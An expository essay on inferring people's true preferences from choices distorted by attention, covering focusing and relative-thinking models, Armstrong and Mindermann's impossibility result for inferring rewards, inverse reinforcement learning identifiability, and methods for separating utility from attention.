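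When attention distorts the weights, identifying preferences requires some restriction, such as an anchor, even for people who make the same choice in every context. If attention to quiet is ½ on Sunday and 0.6 on Tuesday, a person with true weights of 1 and 1 will favour A on both days, although B is better. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that shift with how the options are presented. They show that plausible restrictions of varying strength partially or completely identify the preferences of people who choose consistently across presentations.

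Choices can uniquely determine both attention and preferences if the observer has much richer data than the proof assumes. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) proves this for two models. The data include choices that people make on one attribute at a time, and the paper suggests that online shops collect something similar when customers filter products. The observer also sees menus with a single option, which a person can take or leave. The models assume that the chance of taking it depends on the attribute under consideration and not on the option, so this chance can measure attention.

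These models also have no true weights, because they give each attribute a ranking of the options and a level of attention but no separate number for how much the attribute matters. They cannot represent the difference between a car buyer who seldom thinks about airbags and one who thinks about them but cares little. Basu Mallik and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with the proof, but it does not help an observer who wants to know how much quiet is worth.

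### What bounds buy

An observer with no anchor may still be willing to assume limits. The ratio of the true weights is

θ_quiet / θ_rent = (w_quiet / w_rent) × (a_rent / a_quiet).

On Sunday the first factor is ½. If each attention weight lies between ½ and 1, the second factor lies between ½ and 2, so the ratio of true weights lies between 0.25 and 1. Flat B is better if the ratio is above 0.75, and flat A is better if it is below. The observer has narrowed the range of possible ratios but still does not know which flat to recommend, because the range includes values on both sides of 0.75.

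A cautious adviser might recommend A because the worst-case loss is smaller, without claiming to know that A is better. Measured in units of rent, wrongly recommending A leaves the person worse off by at most 1, and wrongly recommending B by at most 2.

Adding Tuesday's choices determines the true weight on quiet. Attention to quiet doubled, which is possible within the permitted range only if it rose from ½ to 1, so the true weight on quiet must be exactly 1. But attention to rent did not change and could still be anything from ½ to 1, so the ratio of true weights lies between 0.5 and 1. The recommendation is still undetermined, and now depends only on whether the person gives rent more than three quarters of its proper weight.

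Weak assumptions can also help when people overlook whole options. Molinari discusses a model by Cattaneo and colleagues in which several preference rankings, each with its own pattern of attention, can fit the same choices. The number of rankings that fit can fall substantially if we assume that people notice both options often enough when they face only two.

### What survives

Some conclusions require only the assumption that attention weights are positive. Multiplying a true weight by a positive attention weight does not change its sign, so the resulting decision weight has the same sign as the true weight. An observer can therefore infer from people's choices whether they like living near a school, but not how strongly they feel about it.

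The signs are enough to rank some options. Suppose flat E saves 3 units of rent, as flat A does, and also offers 1 unit of quiet. E is better than A for anyone who likes quiet at all. An option that is at least as good on every attribute and better on one has the higher true value, whatever the attention weights. But most interesting choices involve a trade-off, and then the signs alone are not enough to rank the options.

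Bounds on attention let the observer also rank some options that involve trade-offs. Suppose every attention weight lies between L and 1. An option is certainly better than its rival if its total advantages, measured with the decision weights, are more than 1/L times its total disadvantages. On Sunday, flat A's advantage in rent counts for 3 and its disadvantage in quiet for 2, a ratio of 1.5. With L = ½ the ratio would have to exceed 2, so the observer can't tell which flat is better. If the observer knew that every attention weight was above two thirds, they could conclude that A is better.

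Choices reveal the signs of the true weights only if each attribute has a single attention weight within a menu. The salience model of Bordalo and colleagues violates this condition because price can count for more on one bottle than on another in the same menu. If the observer assumes nothing about how people's values lead to their choices, even the signs can't be inferred.

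## The general impossibility result for agents of unknown rationality

Distorted attention is only one reason people's behaviour can depart from what they want. They also misjudge odds, give in to temptation and forget things, and an observer may not know which of these is happening. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in one line that an observer who knows nothing about how a person's reward leads to their behaviour can learn nothing about the reward from the behaviour. They then argued that preferring simple explanations would not help, which is more surprising and more open to dispute.

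### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two functions. The reward R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer sees the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it. Attention weights belong to the planner. The Sunday viewer's planner, for example, halves the weight on quiet before comparing the flats.

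The observer in this set-up knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. In Amin and Singh's mazes, an observer could learn what a rational agent wanted by moving the walls. Here the observer already knows what the agent would do in every maze, but still cannot determine what the agent wants when its rationality is unknown.

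The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. The policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

Suppose the Sunday viewer chooses without random error and so always takes flat A, which has lower rent but is noisy. Someone who cares mostly about rent would do the same, and so would someone who hates saving money and reliably picks whichever flat they like less. We find the last explanation absurd, but it fits the behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is without a further premise.

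### What the ignorance costs

If an adviser cannot identify the reward, a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how safe its advice can be under every possible reward. The theorem is about regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would have earned. It applies to a machine that sees rewards through a channel that may corrupt them. If the channel can corrupt rewards in any way, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

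The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, which is 1 − R if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some corruption makes the two look identical to the machine, so it acts the same way under both, and it misses under one whatever reward it earns under the other. Its average regret across the pair is half the largest possible regret, so its regret under at least one of them must be at least that large.

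The same reasoning applies to an adviser who sees behaviour and knows nothing about the planner. Suppose each of two flats could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the client. Whichever flat the adviser recommends, the other could be worth 1 more. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to ½, and the adviser cannot guarantee less, however long they watch the client. With three flats, the best strategy is to choose at random, which limits the expected loss to ⅔.

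A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, objected that this part was not new, because an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown corruption. The reviewer recommended emphasizing the argument about simplicity more.

### Why simplicity does not help

Results like these are common in the theory of learning, and the standard way around them is to favor simpler explanations. Someone who has seen the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 cannot rule out that the next one is 37, but "add two" is a much simpler rule than any that gives 37. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. The hope is that the true planner and reward have a shorter program than the absurd alternatives.

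They described three pairs that fit any policy and are almost as short as possible. The table applies them to the person who always takes flat A over flat B.

| Planner | Reward | Advice that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Either flat will do |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Take A |
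| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Take B |

The anti-greedy pair implies the right advice for the Sunday viewer, but only because it implies that everyone should do the opposite of what they do.

All three pairs are within a few lines of code of the minimum length. In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Turning that program into any of the three pairs takes only a few more lines. For the greedy pair, the reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches the policy's, and the planner loops over the actions and keeps the one with the highest reward.

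Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that every planner-reward pair has an opposite of about the same length. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input before doing what p does. Choosing the shorter pair could therefore give the wrong answer even in an ordinary case. A program that models a commuter can store travel time and minimize it, or store minus the travel time and maximize it. The first version is shorter by a minus sign, but if we read the stored quantity as the reward, it describes a commuter who prefers longer trips and always takes the fastest route by mistake.

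The opposite reward is sometimes plausible. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and infer that he probably has weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead Alice to call.

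### How strong the premises are

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann excluded such languages by requiring that steps like flipping a sign or looping over actions add at most c bits, where c is a number "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

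They never calculated c. The NIPS reviewer, who had read an earlier draft with a different formal argument, complained that its constant could be large and asked for an upper limit. The constant's size matters because, in the usual way of turning complexity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the true pair had the shortest program and the three degenerate pairs were each 20 bits longer, we would choose the true pair with great confidence if we preferred simpler explanations. For the argument to work, the degenerate pairs must be close to the minimum, and the reasonable pair, the one that people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes, must be further from it.

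Armstrong and Mindermann offered this as a conjecture and gave three reasons for it. The first is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In a well-known experiment, the amount people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get the size of every such effect right. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they make a person either perfect or wrong at every step.

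Their second reason is that judgements about rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about the rational answer to some standard puzzles, and change their minds when they hear arguments. A reasonable pair would therefore have to include information about whose judgement it follows. Their third reason is that people have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values for a very long time without finding one.

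These reasons are inconclusive because they don't show that a reasonable pair is longer than the shortest program for human behaviour. The pair may well be complicated, but so is the behaviour. People may act as they do because they have wants and make flawed plans to satisfy them. The shortest program for their behaviour might then compute it from those wants and plans, in which case it would already contain the details about bias, and they would add no length to the pair. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, since each would have to contain the true pair to generate the policy.

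The argument may also prove too much. We could explain the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. A fairly good reply is that physicists mostly want predictions, which they can get from a program however we label its parts. The degenerate pairs also predict behaviour perfectly, but anyone who wants to promote the reward and correct the mistakes needs to know which part of the program is which.

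Another NIPS reviewer objected that existing methods perform well enough in practice, even though they do not guarantee finding the true reward either. The reply is much the same. A machine that only has to imitate a driver can use any pair of planner and reward that fits the driver's behaviour, but a machine that should drive better than the driver, in the way the driver would want, cannot use just any such pair.

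So the conjecture remains unproved. I think it has a fair chance of being true, for a reason that Armstrong and Mindermann did not stress. The shortest program for what a person does may look like a model of a brain, with many parts and no obvious line between wants and planning, in which case an observer could not use simplicity to decide where to draw the line.

### Adding assumptions about people

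The other weak point is that Armstrong and Mindermann allow every conceivable planner, including ones that ignore the reward. Two ways to exclude these planners and keep the rest of the method do not work. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows an observer to divide situations into two groups by some simple rule and use the indifferent pair for one group and the greedy pair for the other. Counting a program's running time as well as its length also fails, since the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself.

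Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem. Their answers are part of their behaviour, so the policy already includes them. A planner can produce false statements as easily as bad choices, so the observer needs some reason to believe the answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply. These are premises about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. They often agree that somebody has made a mistake, which they could not do from observation alone if the theorem is right. The sales-tax study's assumption that shoppers choose correctly when the tag includes the tax is also normative.

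### If the planner only distorts attention

If the observer knows that the planner only multiplies each true weight by a positive factor, the observer can rule out every explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want. The proof of the half-regret theorem then no longer works, because it requires the reverse of every reward to be possible.

The flats example shows how much this helps. Let each true weight lie between −1 and 1. If the planner could be anything, a wrong choice between A and B could mean a loss of up to 7, and the best an adviser can guarantee is an expected loss of at most 3.5, by tossing a coin. If the adviser knows the attention factors are positive and sees that both decision weights are positive, both true weights must lie between 0 and 1. Recommending A could then mean a loss of almost 4, and recommending B a loss of almost 3, so the adviser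 can limit the expected loss to about 1.7 by recommending A with probability 3/7 and B otherwise.

The relative size of the weights is as uncertain as before, and simplicity does not determine it. The descriptions of the Sunday viewer and of the fully attentive neighbour contain the same four numbers, three 1s and a ½, so neither is simpler.

Less tidy decision weights, such as 1, 0.37 and 2.4, have two especially short explanations. The person either attends equally to everything and has those true weights, or values everything equally and has those attention weights. These explanations resemble the greedy pair, which puts all the information in the reward, and the indifferent pair, which puts it all in the planner. An explanation in which values and attention both vary is longer than either. Simplicity could be more useful if attention changed from menu to menu according to a short rule,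 because constant attention would then no longer fit the choices.

### Learning the planner from data

Researchers were trying to infer biases and preferences together before the impossibility result appeared. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who might have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, for some constant k, which makes nearby rewards especially tempting. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

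In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated walker ends up at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on one. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for it, gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, because on one outing the walker seemed to be heading there before giving in to a doughnut shop on the way.

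To get this answer, they had to assume that the walker either discounted hyperbolically or did not discount at all, and that the better an option was, given the walker's beliefs and discounting, the more likely the walker was to choose it. They also had to set prior probabilities, and the figure of 0.59 rose when they gave very noisy choice a lower prior. In a separate test with similar walks, 120 people also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. That is some evidence that the model's normative assumptions match people's. It can't show that those assumptions are correct, because the walkers were drawings on a grid with no preferences to check against.

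In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid choosing a list of biases by training a neural network to act as the planner. They tested it on 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around small grids. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and some were optimal, and half also acted noisily. Because the agents were simulated, the researchers knew their true rewards.

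They assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone cannot identify the rewards, because an agent that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes its negative. So they added one of two assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started with a planning network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

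The table compares these versions with learners that assumed a fixed planner, and with one that adjusted everything together from a random start. The middle column gives the reward that a good planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum. The last column gives how often the learner predicted an optimal agent's next action in new grids.

| Learner | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
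|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal planner | 67% | 61% |
| Assumes a noisily optimal planner | 80% | 60% |
| Knows the reward in some tasks | 90% | 62% |
| Starts from a near-optimal planner | 86% | 64% |
| Has neither assumption | 3% | 72% |

The learner with neither assumption predicted the optimal agent best but learned almost nothing about the agents' rewards. This result, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect, shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a learner has found the right reward.

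For an optimal agent, a learner that used an exact planning algorithm earned 98 percent of the maximum, compared with about 87 percent for the version that learned the planner with a network and knew some rewards. But the exact algorithm assumed an agent without noise, and the learner that used it earned only 9 percent for an agent that was optimal apart from noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners would need both data and known facts about human biases.

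*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reached a more hopeful result for yes-or-no decisions made with incomplete information, such as a doctor's decision whether to treat a patient. It proved that an observer can identify exactly how bad the person considers one type of mistake compared with the other, even if the person does not decide optimally, and that more uncertain decisions make this easier. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem only because the analysis still restricts how people decide, since an observer who had to consider every possible planner could not rule out any trade-off between the two mistakes.

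### What stays unknown when the planner is known

Even a correct model of the planner may leave several rewards possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which ones by treating a known planner as a function from rewards to policies and grouping together rewards that lead to the same policy. Behaviour can reveal which group contains the true reward, but it can't distinguish between rewards within that group. That is enough only if the answer to the question at hand is the same for every reward in the group.

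For an agent with logit noise, all rewards in the group give the same ranking of policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. For a perfectly optimal agent, the rewards in a group have the same best policies but usually give different rankings of the others.

This agreement can disappear when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the outcomes give an expected reward of 1, and so do rewards of 1,001 and −999. An observer cannot tell from behaviour which pair is correct. If the first outcome's probability then rises to 51 percent, the expected reward stays at 1 for the first pair but rises to 21 for the second. Skalse and Abate proved that, for every true reward, there are others that fit the behaviour equally well but are as different as possible once the transition probabilities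 change, however slightly. Nearly any change in the discount factor has the same effect. An observer could exclude rewards as extreme as 1,001 and −999 only by adding another premise about what people want.

Skalse and Abate also proved a general version of the point about simplicity. Suppose two people have different rewards that lead to the same behaviour but call for different advice. Any fixed rule for choosing between the rewards, whether or not it picks the simpler one, will be wrong for one of them. The rule can still be right most of the time if most people have the kind of reward it picks, but the observer would need a reason to believe that they do.

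The companion paper *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers planners with a known bias. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. Before buying, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worth doing. Once they have the membership, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

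Someone who foresees this and chooses without noise will not buy the membership, and neither will someone who gets no benefit from exercise. They behave the same way, but only the first might welcome a commitment device that made them go to the gym. Skalse and Abate proved that the problem is general. Even if the observer knows exactly how a person discounts, behaviour usually does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy unless the discounting is exponential.

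## Recovering both utility and attention by varying the menu

The proof that choices reveal only the product of true weight and attention assumed that attention weights stay the same from menu to menu. In the focusing model, each attribute's attention weight changes with its range in the menu, which an experimenter can control. Kőszegi and Szeidl describe in an appendix how an observer could use this to recover both utility and attention from choices. The observer first measures utility from choices that attention does not distort, then measures how far other choices depart from what that utility predicts.

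### Choices that attention does not distort

Kőszegi and Szeidl call a trade-off between two options balanced if each option is better on the same number of attributes, and each option's advantages are all the same size in utility. A focuser gets such a choice right if one of the two options is the best in the menu and no other option widens any of the ranges. The simplest case is a menu of two options that differ on two attributes, like flats A and B.

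In the first step, the observer offers two flats. One saves p units of rent and has a level of quiet x. The other saves nothing and has quiet x + q. The observer adjusts q until the person is indifferent. Let a be the utility of the rent saving and b the utility of the extra quiet. These are also the ranges of the two attributes in this menu, so indifference means that

g(a) × a = g(b) × b.

Since g rises with the range, g(Δ) × Δ rises too, so the two sides can be equal only if a = b. The observer then knows that p units of rent are worth as much to the person as q units of quiet. Attention may have raised both weights, but it raised them by the same factor because the ranges are equal.

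If utility is a weighted sum, one comparison like this gives the ratio of the true weights. If it isn't, the observer repeats the comparison with a very small p at many starting levels of quiet. The ratio p/q then shows how much a little more quiet is worth at each level, and adding up these values gives the whole utility curve for quiet. For example, if 1 extra decibel of quiet makes up for $10 of rent on a noisy street, but it takes 2 on a quiet street, then an extra decibel is worth half as much on the quiet street. The same method then gives the curve for rent.

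The observer can safely use only the point of indifference, because focusing exaggerates differences in value even when it doesn't change which flat ranks higher. If choices are noisy, the observer has to find the menu in which the person picks each flat half the time. Suppose a focuser has true weights of 1 on both rent and quiet, and the attention weight on each is the square root of its range. Flats A and B then score 3√3 = 5.2 and 4√4 = 8, instead of 3 and 4. Flats C and D score 2.8 and 1, instead of 2 and 1. An observer who fits a logit model with fixed weights to these choices gets 2.02 for rent and 2.22 for quiet. Both estimates are about twice the true weights, and their ratio is off by 10 percent.

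Kőszegi and Szeidl think that balanced decisions are rare in ordinary life, but they prove that focusers choose better when a decision is closer to balanced. In their tax example, evading $80 costs 1,000 other people 10 cents each, so someone who cares equally about everyone should disapprove. If that person is a focuser with the square-root rule, they weigh a gain of 716 against a loss of 32 when asked about one evader, and approve. For 100 evaders, who together cost each of the 1,000 people $10, they weigh about 71,600 against 31,600 and still approve. For 1,000 evaders, they weigh 716,000 against 1,000,000 and disapprove. An observer who wants to know what this person thinks of tax evasion should therefore ask about the largest case.

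### Measuring attention with a third option

The second step requires a menu in which attention does distort the choice, so the observer adds a third option. Suppose the first step has shown that our focuser values a unit of rent and a unit of quiet equally. The observer now offers three flats, one of which has a garden.

| Flat | Rent saved | Quiet | Garden | True value | Value weighted by attention |
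|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 3.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| H | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

F is included to widen the ranges to 1 for rent and 4 for quiet, not to be chosen. Without it, the ranges would be 0.2 and 0.1, the choice between G and H would be balanced, and the person would correctly take G. F has a garden because it would otherwise be worse than the other flats on everything, and the person might dismiss it without considering it.

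With F in the menu, the attention weights are √1 = 1 for rent and √4 = 2 for quiet. Moving from H to G means giving up 0.1 of quiet, which counts for 0.2, so it takes 0.2 of rent to make up for it. The observer doesn't know the attention weights but can find this indifference point by adjusting H's rent. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives

g(4) × 0.1 = g(1) × 0.2.

If we set g(1) = 1, then g(4) = 2. Repeating the step with a widest quiet value of 9 instead of 4 would give g(9) = 3, and the observer can trace out the whole function this way.

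A naive observer who sees only the three-flat menu would conclude that quiet is worth twice as much to this person as rent. That observer would recommend a flat with 3 units of quiet over one that saves 5 units of rent, although the first is worth 3 to the person and the second is worth 5. If the observer also saw the person choose G from the menu without F, no fixed pair of weights would fit both menus, and the observer would probably attribute the difference to noise.

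We can harmlessly set g(1) to 1 and measure all utilities in units of the first bit of rent saved. After the two steps, the observer can predict the choice from any other finite menu and say which option is best for the person. These predictions can fail, so the observer can test the model. Kőszegi and Szeidl argue that once we know the attributes, the model is as falsifiable as the standard theory of choice.

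### Why the procedure also works for relative thinkers

The first step assumed that g rises, but only to show that g(Δ) × Δ rises. The step therefore also works for relative thinkers, for whom Bushong and colleagues require the same product to rise. With γ = −0.34, for instance, weight times range is Δ^0.66, which rises. In the limiting case where weight times range is constant, the person would notice only percentages of the range and be indifferent between every pair of flats in the first step, so the observer would learn nothing.

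The second step then shows whether the person is a focuser or a relative thinker. A relative thinker with γ = −0.34 gives quiet a weight of 0.62 when its range is 4, so only 0.062 of rent makes up for 0.1 of quiet. Bushong and colleagues describe a quicker test that needs only one choice. The menu has three options: nothing, apples worth 1 with oranges worth 2.5, and apples worth ½ with oranges worth 3. The last two are both worth 3.5 in total, but the range is 1 for apples and 3 for oranges, so a focuser takes the option with more oranges and a relative thinker takes the other.

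The observer therefore doesn't need to choose between the two range models in advance, the step that led to the wrong correction in the jobs example. But the procedure doesn't work for every model of attention. Under the salience model of Bordalo and colleagues, a person can choose the option with lower utility even when there are only two options with two attributes.

Bushong and colleagues give the example of two equally good jobs, X ($100,000 and 199 days off) and Y ($110,000 and 189 days off). Each salary is $5,000 from the average of $105,000, and each number of days off is 5 from the average of 194. The salary difference is larger relative to its average, so salary is salient and the person strictly prefers Y. If the same person leaves out weekends, the jobs offer 95 and 85 days of vacation. Each is still 5 days from the average, but the average is now only 90, so vacation is salient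 and the person prefers X. An observer who used such choices to measure utility would get a different value for a day off depending on how the person counts days.

### What the observer has to assume

Kőszegi and Szeidl state some of their assumptions outright. The observer must know how products translate into attributes, there must be at least three attributes, and the observer must be able to vary each one separately. The last condition is hard to meet with real flats, since those on quiet streets also tend to be further from shops and stations. Utility must also be a sum of smooth functions, one for each attribute. And the options in the menu must be the ones the person compares. A renter who remembers last week's much cheaper flat has a wider range of rents in mind than the observer thinks.

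The procedure also assumes that only the range matters. If Daviet and Webb's evidence against this assumption holds generally, the g that an observer measures with flat F would depend on the other options on the menu.

It is also unclear whether the same function g applies to every kind of menu. Bondi and colleagues found that ranges had no effect when options had two attributes, but had a focusing effect when options had four. The first step works either way, because a person with no range effects also chooses correctly in two-attribute menus, but the second step is less reliable.

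Bushong and colleagues model a person subject to both forces. In one version with three attributes, the attribute with the widest range gets twice as much attention as either of the others if those two have equal ranges. In the menu of F, G and H, quiet would get twice the attention of rent, while relative thinking with γ = −0.34 would multiply quiet's weight by 0.62. The observer would measure g(4) as about 1.25 and take the person for a focuser. If F had no garden, leaving only two attributes, the same measurement would give 0.62 and the observer would take the person for a relative thinker. Each measurement would be accurate for its own menu, but the observer couldn't safely apply either one to a menu with six attributes.

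Recovering both utility and attention depends mostly on the two remaining assumptions. The first is that consumption utility measures welfare, which no choice can confirm. The second is that every attribute has the same function g, so two attributes with equal ranges in utility get equal attention. This equality provides the anchor that is always needed to separate true weights from attention.

### An attribute that always gets less attention

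Suppose that quiet gets only one-eighth of the attention that its range would normally attract, in every menu, perhaps because listings never mention it. The attention weight on quiet is then √Δ/8, while rent keeps its normal weight of √Δ. At the indifference point in the first step,

a^(3/2) = (1/8) × b^(3/2), so a = (1/8)^(2/3) × b = b/4.

The observer assumes that the two attributes share one g and so concludes that a = b. The procedure therefore recovers only a quarter of the true utility of quiet. Neglect removes seven-eighths of the attention to quiet, but the error is smaller than that because the true range of quiet is four times as wide as the observer thinks. The wider range doubles the attention to quiet, which offsets part of the loss.

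The second step does not expose the mistake. Let û be the recovered utility of quiet in some option and Δ̂ the recovered range, so that the true values are 4û and 4Δ̂. The contribution of quiet to the option's score is

(1/8) × √(4Δ̂) × 4û = √Δ̂ × û.

This is the same amount that quiet would contribute for someone who gave it normal attention but cared about it a quarter as much. The two people make the same choices from every menu, however many options and attributes it has, so no experiment with menus can tell them apart.

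They still need different advice. Suppose one person has a true weight of 4 on quiet but neglects it in this way, while a neighbour has a true weight of 1 and doesn't neglect it. Both have a weight of 1 on rent. They are offered flat C, which saves 2 units of rent, and flat D, which has 1 unit of quiet. Both see a score of 2.8 for C and 1 for D, so they take C. This is right for the neighbour, but the first person would be better off with D, which is worth 4 to them, while C is worth 2.

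The same thing happens whenever g is a power function, Δ^γ. If an attribute always gets a fraction f of normal attention, the observer's estimate of its utility is f^(1/(1+γ)) times the true value. When f is one-eighth, the estimate is one-eighth of the true value if there are no range effects (γ = 0). For a relative thinker with γ = −0.34, it is about one twenty-third, because the wide true range lowers attention further. An observer who uses the procedure on relative thinkers could therefore make a larger error about a neglected attribute than one who ignores range effects and makes no correction for them.

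If g is not a power function, its shape could reveal the neglect. Suppose g(Δ) = 1 + Δ and quiet again gets one-eighth of normal attention. For very small trades, g is close to 1 for both attributes, so quiet seems to be worth one-eighth of its true value. The observer then tries a large trade in which the extra quiet has a true utility of 8. Based on the small trades, a rent saving worth 1 should balance it. But the weighted value of the quiet is ⅛ × (1 + 8) × 8 = 9, so the saving must be worth about 2.54, since (1 + 2.54) × 2.54 ≈ 9. If both attributes shared the same g, balanced trades of different sizes would imply the same relative value for quiet, so this discrepancy would show that the assumption of a shared g is wrong.

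To work out the true utility from the discrepancy, the observer would still have to assume that the attention functions of rent and quiet have the same shape and differ only by a constant factor. If each attribute can have its own function, then multiplying the utility of quiet by any number c and replacing its attention function g(Δ) with g(Δ/c)/c leaves every score unchanged. This extends the earlier proof from fixed attention weights to weights that vary with the menu.

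I doubt that many everyday attributes share the same g. Sellers print prices in large type and rarely advertise how noisy a product is. Kőszegi and Szeidl cite evidence that people respond much more to the price of harmful products than to their health consequences. They attribute this to concentration, because the buyer pays at one moment while the harm to health is spread over many years. But people would also respond weakly to health if they gave it less attention in every menu. An experimenter could test for concentration by describing the same harm as one large loss or as many small ones, but this would not reveal any constant neglect of health.

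### One attribute or two

The observer also needs to know which features the person treats as separate attributes. Extending the same procedure can help identify them from choices. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's example, a phone company sells a data plan and a mobile TV plan. The observer finds the most a customer will pay for the data plan alone and the most they will add to get TV as well, then offers both plans for the sum of the two amounts.

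Suppose each amount is $10. A customer who treats both plans as parts of one attribute, "service quality", faces a balanced choice at $20 and is indifferent. If the plans are separate attributes, a focuser weighs two small advantages against one large cost and refuses. With the square-root rule, the focuser would pay at most $15.87 for both plans. Bushong and colleagues adapt the test to a car and a car radio, and note that a relative thinker who treats the two as separate will strictly prefer to buy both. With γ = −0.34, a relative thinker would pay up to $28.58 for the two phone plans. The same three questions can therefore also show whether attention rises or falls with the range.

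If the customer is indifferent, though, the observer can't be sure that the plans form one attribute, because a customer whose attention does not depend on ranges would be indifferent too. The test also requires a list of features to start from and a way to offer each one separately. If the customer treated mobile TV as two attributes, an observer who could only sell it whole couldn't detect this.

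The phone example shows a problem with a common way of measuring value, asking people what they would pay. Bushong and colleagues compare a good with two features worth 2 each to a good with a single feature worth 4. A relative thinker choosing directly between them is correctly indifferent. But with γ = −0.34, the relative thinker would pay 5.7 for the first good and 4 for the second, and a focuser with the square-root rule would pay 3.2 and 4. This affects experiments like Somerville's, which used measures of what products were worth to people to estimate how attention changes with the range. Those measures avoid the problem if people treat a backpack's quality as one attribute. If people think separately about its size, straps and colour, the measures already contain some of the distortion the experiment was meant to estimate.

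### Filtering biases out of existing choices

Most observers can't design menus and have to use records of choices that people have already made. Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, proposes a method that looks for contradictions in such records. Suppose a shopper buys basket X when they could have afforded basket Y, and on another day buys Y when X would have cost less. No stable utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases. The economist Sidney Afriat devised an index that measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction to which we can shrink every budget and still remove all the contradictions. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

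Seror assumes that a bias moves each choice toward or away from some reference point r:

observed amount = r + m × (unbiased amount − r).

An m below 1 means inattention, because the person stays too close to the reference, while an m above 1 means salience, because the person exaggerates the difference from it. The observer undoes the distortion for each possible m, recalculates the index, and keeps the m that makes the choices most consistent. If several values do equally well, the observer keeps the one closest to 1. Finally, the observer fits a utility function to the corrected choices.

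Seror applied this to an experiment by Choi and colleagues with 1,182 adults. Each divided points between two accounts 25 times, at varying exchange rates, knowing that only one account would pay out, with equal odds for each. Seror used the safe split, which puts the same amount in both accounts, as the reference point. The correction raised the average consistency score from 0.88 to above 0.99, and about three quarters of the participants had an m above 1.

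The correction also lowered the average estimate of risk aversion from 0.94 to 0.79. In the original data, women were more risk-averse than men by 0.26, and people over 65 were more risk-averse than those under 35 by 0.48. Both gaps shrank to 0.03 after the correction. Seror concludes that the apparent caution of these groups may be mostly bias. The gap between the most and least educated participants hardly changed, going from 0.17 to 0.19.

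These results call for caution, partly because they depend on the reference point. When Seror used the random split at which the computer started each task as the reference point, the consistency score rose only to 0.95, and average risk aversion rose slightly, to 0.97. Seror also says it is unresolved which model of bias is right.

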